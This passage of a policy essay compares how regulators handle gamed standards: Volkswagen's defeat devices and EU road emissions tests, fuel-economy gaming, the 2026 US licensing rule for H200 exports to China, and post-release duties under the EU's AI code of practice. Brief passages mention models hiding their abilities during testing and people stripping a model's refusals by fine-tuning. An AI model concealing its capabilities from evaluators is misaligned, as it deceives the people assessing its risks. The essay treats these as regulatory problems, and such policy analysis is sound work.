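A late decision does less damage in tax than in export control. A tax authority that wins after 15 years can collect the money with interest, but a government that wins a case about a chip can't recover the models that buyers have trained on it. A purpose standard for products therefore works better if the regulator applies it before the sale. The regulator could allow anything below a low threshold without review, and test stronger products on a training job to give their makers a binding answer within, say, 60 days. The 25-day notice in the 2023 rule was a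 step towards this, but it would have to cover a much wider range of chips, since the H20 fell just outside it.

### Road tests after Volkswagen

Vehicle regulators combine a numerical emission limit with a purpose standard, which is the ban on defeat devices. The ban covers cars that meet the limit only in the laboratory. Manufacturers know their software far better than inspectors do, so the rules also require them to disclose it.

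American rules already required carmakers to disclose such software when Volkswagen hid the software it used to detect emissions tests. Volkswagen lied, so the requirement did not expose the fraud, but it made failing to disclose an offence and gave regulators grounds to withhold certificates. The European Union had banned defeat devices in 2007 without requiring comparable detail. It added a duty to document such software in 2016.

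The ban also covers devices that do not recognise tests. After the scandal, Volkswagen updated the software in its European cars to remove a defeat device, but the update left one of the NOx controls fully working only between 15 and 33 °C. Much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for much of the year. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this temperature limit was also a defeat device, and that a manufacturer could not justify such a device as engine protection if it would operate for most of the year.

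The EU also responded by testing cars on the road. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test, in which a car drives for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic with measuring equipment attached to its exhaust. The route combines city, country and motorway driving. A car's software can't easily distinguish the test from a customer's journey.

The permitted result is the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor. For NOx from diesel cars, the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre.

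| First applied to new models | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

Part of the allowance covered measurement error, because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's. The rest gave manufacturers time to redesign their engines. A factor of 2.1 still required much lower emissions than earlier diesel cars produced. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that 15 modern diesel cars emitted an average of about 560 milligrams per kilometre on the road, about seven times the 80-milligram limit.

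The TRUE Initiative, which measures the exhaust of passing cars with beams of light, found that diesel cars approved under the road test emitted much less NOx than earlier ones built to the same laboratory limit. The cars belonged to customers, so manufacturers could not have prepared them for the measurements. It is unclear how much of the improvement the road test caused, because manufacturers also faced lawsuits, city driving bans and a collapse in public trust. The newer cars also had fresher catalysts, and some will emit more as they age.

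The road test is valid only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could still tune a car to be clean inside those ranges and dirty outside them. But the ranges cover most journeys, whereas a laboratory cycle covers almost none. A manufacturer gains much less by designing to a test that closely resembles normal use.

### Who gains when makers game a measure

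The gap between official and real fuel consumption in European cars grew without a scandal. The official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide came from laboratory tests. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, real fuel consumption was about 9% above the official figure for cars of 2001 and 42% above it for cars of 2015. Manufacturers could lower the official figure lawfully, for example by testing with low-resistance tyres.

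In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee used records of Dutch drivers' fuel purchases to study the gap between cars' official and actual fuel consumption. The gap grew sharply after the EU began to regulate average carbon dioxide emissions. In their simulations of the car market, buyers gained from the gaming under a wide range of assumptions, even when they believed the official figures.

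Gaming a standard can leave buyers better off. Suppose a manufacturer can meet the standard with better technology, which costs €600 per car and saves the buyer €400 in fuel, or by preparing the test car, which costs €100 per car sold. If the manufacturer passes on its costs in full, the gamed car is €500 cheaper to buy and uses €400 more fuel, so the buyer gains €100. Some buyers lose because the false figure leads them to choose the wrong car, but Reynaert and Sallee found that lower prices generally outweighed this loss. Buyers may not gain if real improvement is cheap or manufacturers keep the savings. The calculation also leaves out the people harmed by the extra carbon dioxide, whom the standard was meant to protect.

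Regulators can't rely on customers to report a product built to get around a rule. Buyers of the H800 wanted as much computing power as the rule would allow, so they had no reason to report that the chip was too powerful.

The EU now collects fuel consumption data that new cars record in use and manufacturers report. In 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in a newer laboratory test, and plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much as in the test. The official figure for hybrids was calculated as if drivers charged them far more often than they did, so it would have been too low even without tampering.

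### Linking Chinese sales to American ones

A US chip licensing rule, in force since 15 January 2026, uses a different kind of limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse certain exports to China. Officials now review applications case by case when the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

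This relaxed the restriction, because the new TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which nearly all licences were refused under the 2023 rule. Nvidia's H200 has the same computing power as the H100, a TPP of about 15,800, but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. The bureau named both chips as examples, so it had evidently set the limits to fit existing products. Under the earlier limits, Nvidia had designed new chips to comply.

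Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Several of the conditions on those sales also work as a remedy for special-purpose chips, though the bureau did not present them that way.

| Condition | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
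|---|---|---|
| Ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth | Selling the newest chips, or weak processors with very fast memory | Fast interconnects, and large clusters of permitted chips |
| Sale of the same chip in the United States | Designing a chip only for China | Chips weak enough to need no licence |
| Exports of at most 50% of American sales | Supplying China before American customers | Concentrating the permitted chips with a few buyers |
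| Independent tests of every shipment | False specifications and specially prepared samples | Changes made after export |
| Checks on customers and remote users | Openly renting the chips to a military user | Users who conceal who they are |

The volume cap does the most to discourage chips made only for China. The exporter has to show that the total TPP of a product it sends to China and Macau will not exceed half the TPP it has shipped to American customers in the same product. If a manufacturer has sold 400,000 units in the United States, it can export 200,000. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so the manufacturer cannot export any.

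The rule's summary also limits it to chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, but the conditions in the regulations do not repeat that date. If the date is not binding, a manufacturer could launch a chip just under both ceilings, sell it cheaply to American customers, and earn the right to sell one in China for every two sold in the United States. This form of threshold design would be much more expensive than slowing a link, but American buyers would at least get the same chip.

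The cap does not limit what a Chinese buyer can build. Licences reportedly allow some companies up to 100,000 H200s each, about 49 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, 100,000 H200s could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 54 days. A cluster that large would probably be less efficient, but the buyer would start with much better hardware than DeepSeek had. The H200's interconnect runs at full speed, and exporters have to report that speed but don't have to limit it.

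The laboratory must be American, test the chips in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It picks its own sample from each batch, so the manufacturer can't hand it a few unusual units. It confirms that the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect speed are no higher than the application states. This is a good check on the specifications of a single chip as shipped, but the rule does not require the laboratory to try to unlock a chip or to measure a cluster.

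Some conditions cover how the chips are used. The buyer has to screen its customers, and the exporter has to list any intended remote users from seven countries, including China and Russia. A buyer that rents out computing power needs the bureau's agreement to transfer model weights trained on the chips to users that the licence does not name. Read literally, this could stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing an open-weight model trained on the chips. The bureau would struggle to prove which chips a model was trained on, and could not undo its publication.

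The rule applies only to exports from the United States. Taiwan makes the H200, so each chip has to be shipped to the United States and then to China. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that officials still deny shipments from other countries to China by default, and that chips brought into the United States for testing would presumably incur a 25% tariff.

A chip that needs no licence avoids all of this. Such chips still have a market, since Chinese companies ordered workstation cards by the million in autumn 2026.

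### The rule's first year

The US government approved sales quickly, but few chips reached mainland China. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and none had received any. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports".

Beijing was the main obstacle. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

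Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. On 1 December the company's forecast for the next quarter still excluded Chinese data-centre computing revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

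This record provides little evidence about whether the conditions work. Chinese import policy held back the chips, so the cap and the laboratory tests never came under much pressure.

The handling of H200 exports raises doubts about case-by-case review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Officials who can weigh purpose can also respond to pressure, and a numerical limit gives them less room to do so. At the July hearing, members of both parties accused Kessler of weak enforcement. Republican Bill Huizenga objected to guidance that he said let Chinese companies keep more advanced Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Carefully written conditions on the H200 achieve little if companies can keep better chips they acquired without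 a licence.

### Duties that continue after a model's release

Chip exporters must satisfy most of these conditions before shipment. A model can gain tools or further training at any time, or become easier to attack, so its rules need to keep applying after release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed duties of this kind. Its safety chapter covers models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, mainly those above the Act's computation threshold. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

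Under the code, signatories have to bring out as much of a model's capability in testing as a realistic attacker could. Testers have to adjust the computation, tools and scaffold, use fine-tuning where appropriate, and reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities. This comes close to measuring C_b(x), the most that somebody could get from the product with a budget b, but the code sets no budget in money or time. Safeguards must also withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, in a way that suits how the developer releases the model.

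A signatory sends its assessment to the EU's AI Office in a model report. It has to update the report when it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools, more computation per answer or an outside event such as a new attack can trigger an update. If the signatory plans the change, it has to finish the update before releasing the changed model. It normally reports at least every six months for its most capable models.

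Signatories also have to report serious incidents. Once they learn that a model was involved, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A developer can report an incident only if it finds out about it. It can check its records for misuse when the model runs on its own servers, but once people run the weights on their own computers, the developer depends on outsiders to tell it.

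The duties also stay with the original developer. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold, so they do not become a provider. The original developer has to assess the risk that people will do this, but nobody has to report on the altered copy.

### Why a recall fails for downloaded weights

The AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company can switch it off within hours, and every customer loses access.

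Car recalls are slower but still effective. The authorities know who owns each car, the car has to go to a garage for repairs, and the authorities can bar an unrepaired car from the road. German authorities barred some Volkswagens whose owners refused the software update.

Recalling an open-weight model is unlikely to remove it from circulation. If people have downloaded the model 100,000 times and 99.9% of them delete it when asked, a hundred copies remain, and any of their owners can upload it again. The people most likely to keep it include those the restriction was meant to stop. A recall can still make the model harder to find, because large hosting sites and cloud companies would remove it, and this may deter casual users but not determined ones.

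Once a model's weights are openly published, the developer can no longer control the copies, so a rule for open weights has to put its strongest requirements before publication. The rule could require the developer to test a maliciously fine-tuned copy first, then release the model in stages, with enough time between stages to act on a bad result. After publication, the useful duties are to warn the public, pay for further tests and help defenders.

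### Costs to research, small developers and trade

Strict rules on publishing weights would obstruct some of the research that justifies those rules. TamperBench, the Safety Gap Toolkit and the studies of unlearning all depended on models that outsiders could download and alter. A regulator could offer researchers supervised access instead, but the developer or an official would then decide who may look for faults. A better compromise is to set the threshold for pre-release tests high enough to exempt the small models used in most of this research.

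A fixed test is hardest on small developers. An exemption based on revenue would help them, but a small company can publish a dangerous model. Testing with the cheapest attacks first is fairer, because it spares many developers the expensive stages. The EU code similarly reduces the work for a model shown to be as safe as one already assessed. Regulators could also pay for the expensive tests, which would remove the developer's influence over the tester.

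Precautions against rule-breakers also burden lawful traders. Every H200 for China has to pass through the United States, even if it is meant for shopping recommendations. Vague rules add a less visible burden, because companies avoid anything that might be forbidden, as the sites that stripped Kerberos of its identity checks did. A purpose standard without advance rulings would encourage the same caution among chip makers, and would favour companies with enough lawyers and political access to find out what officials will accept.
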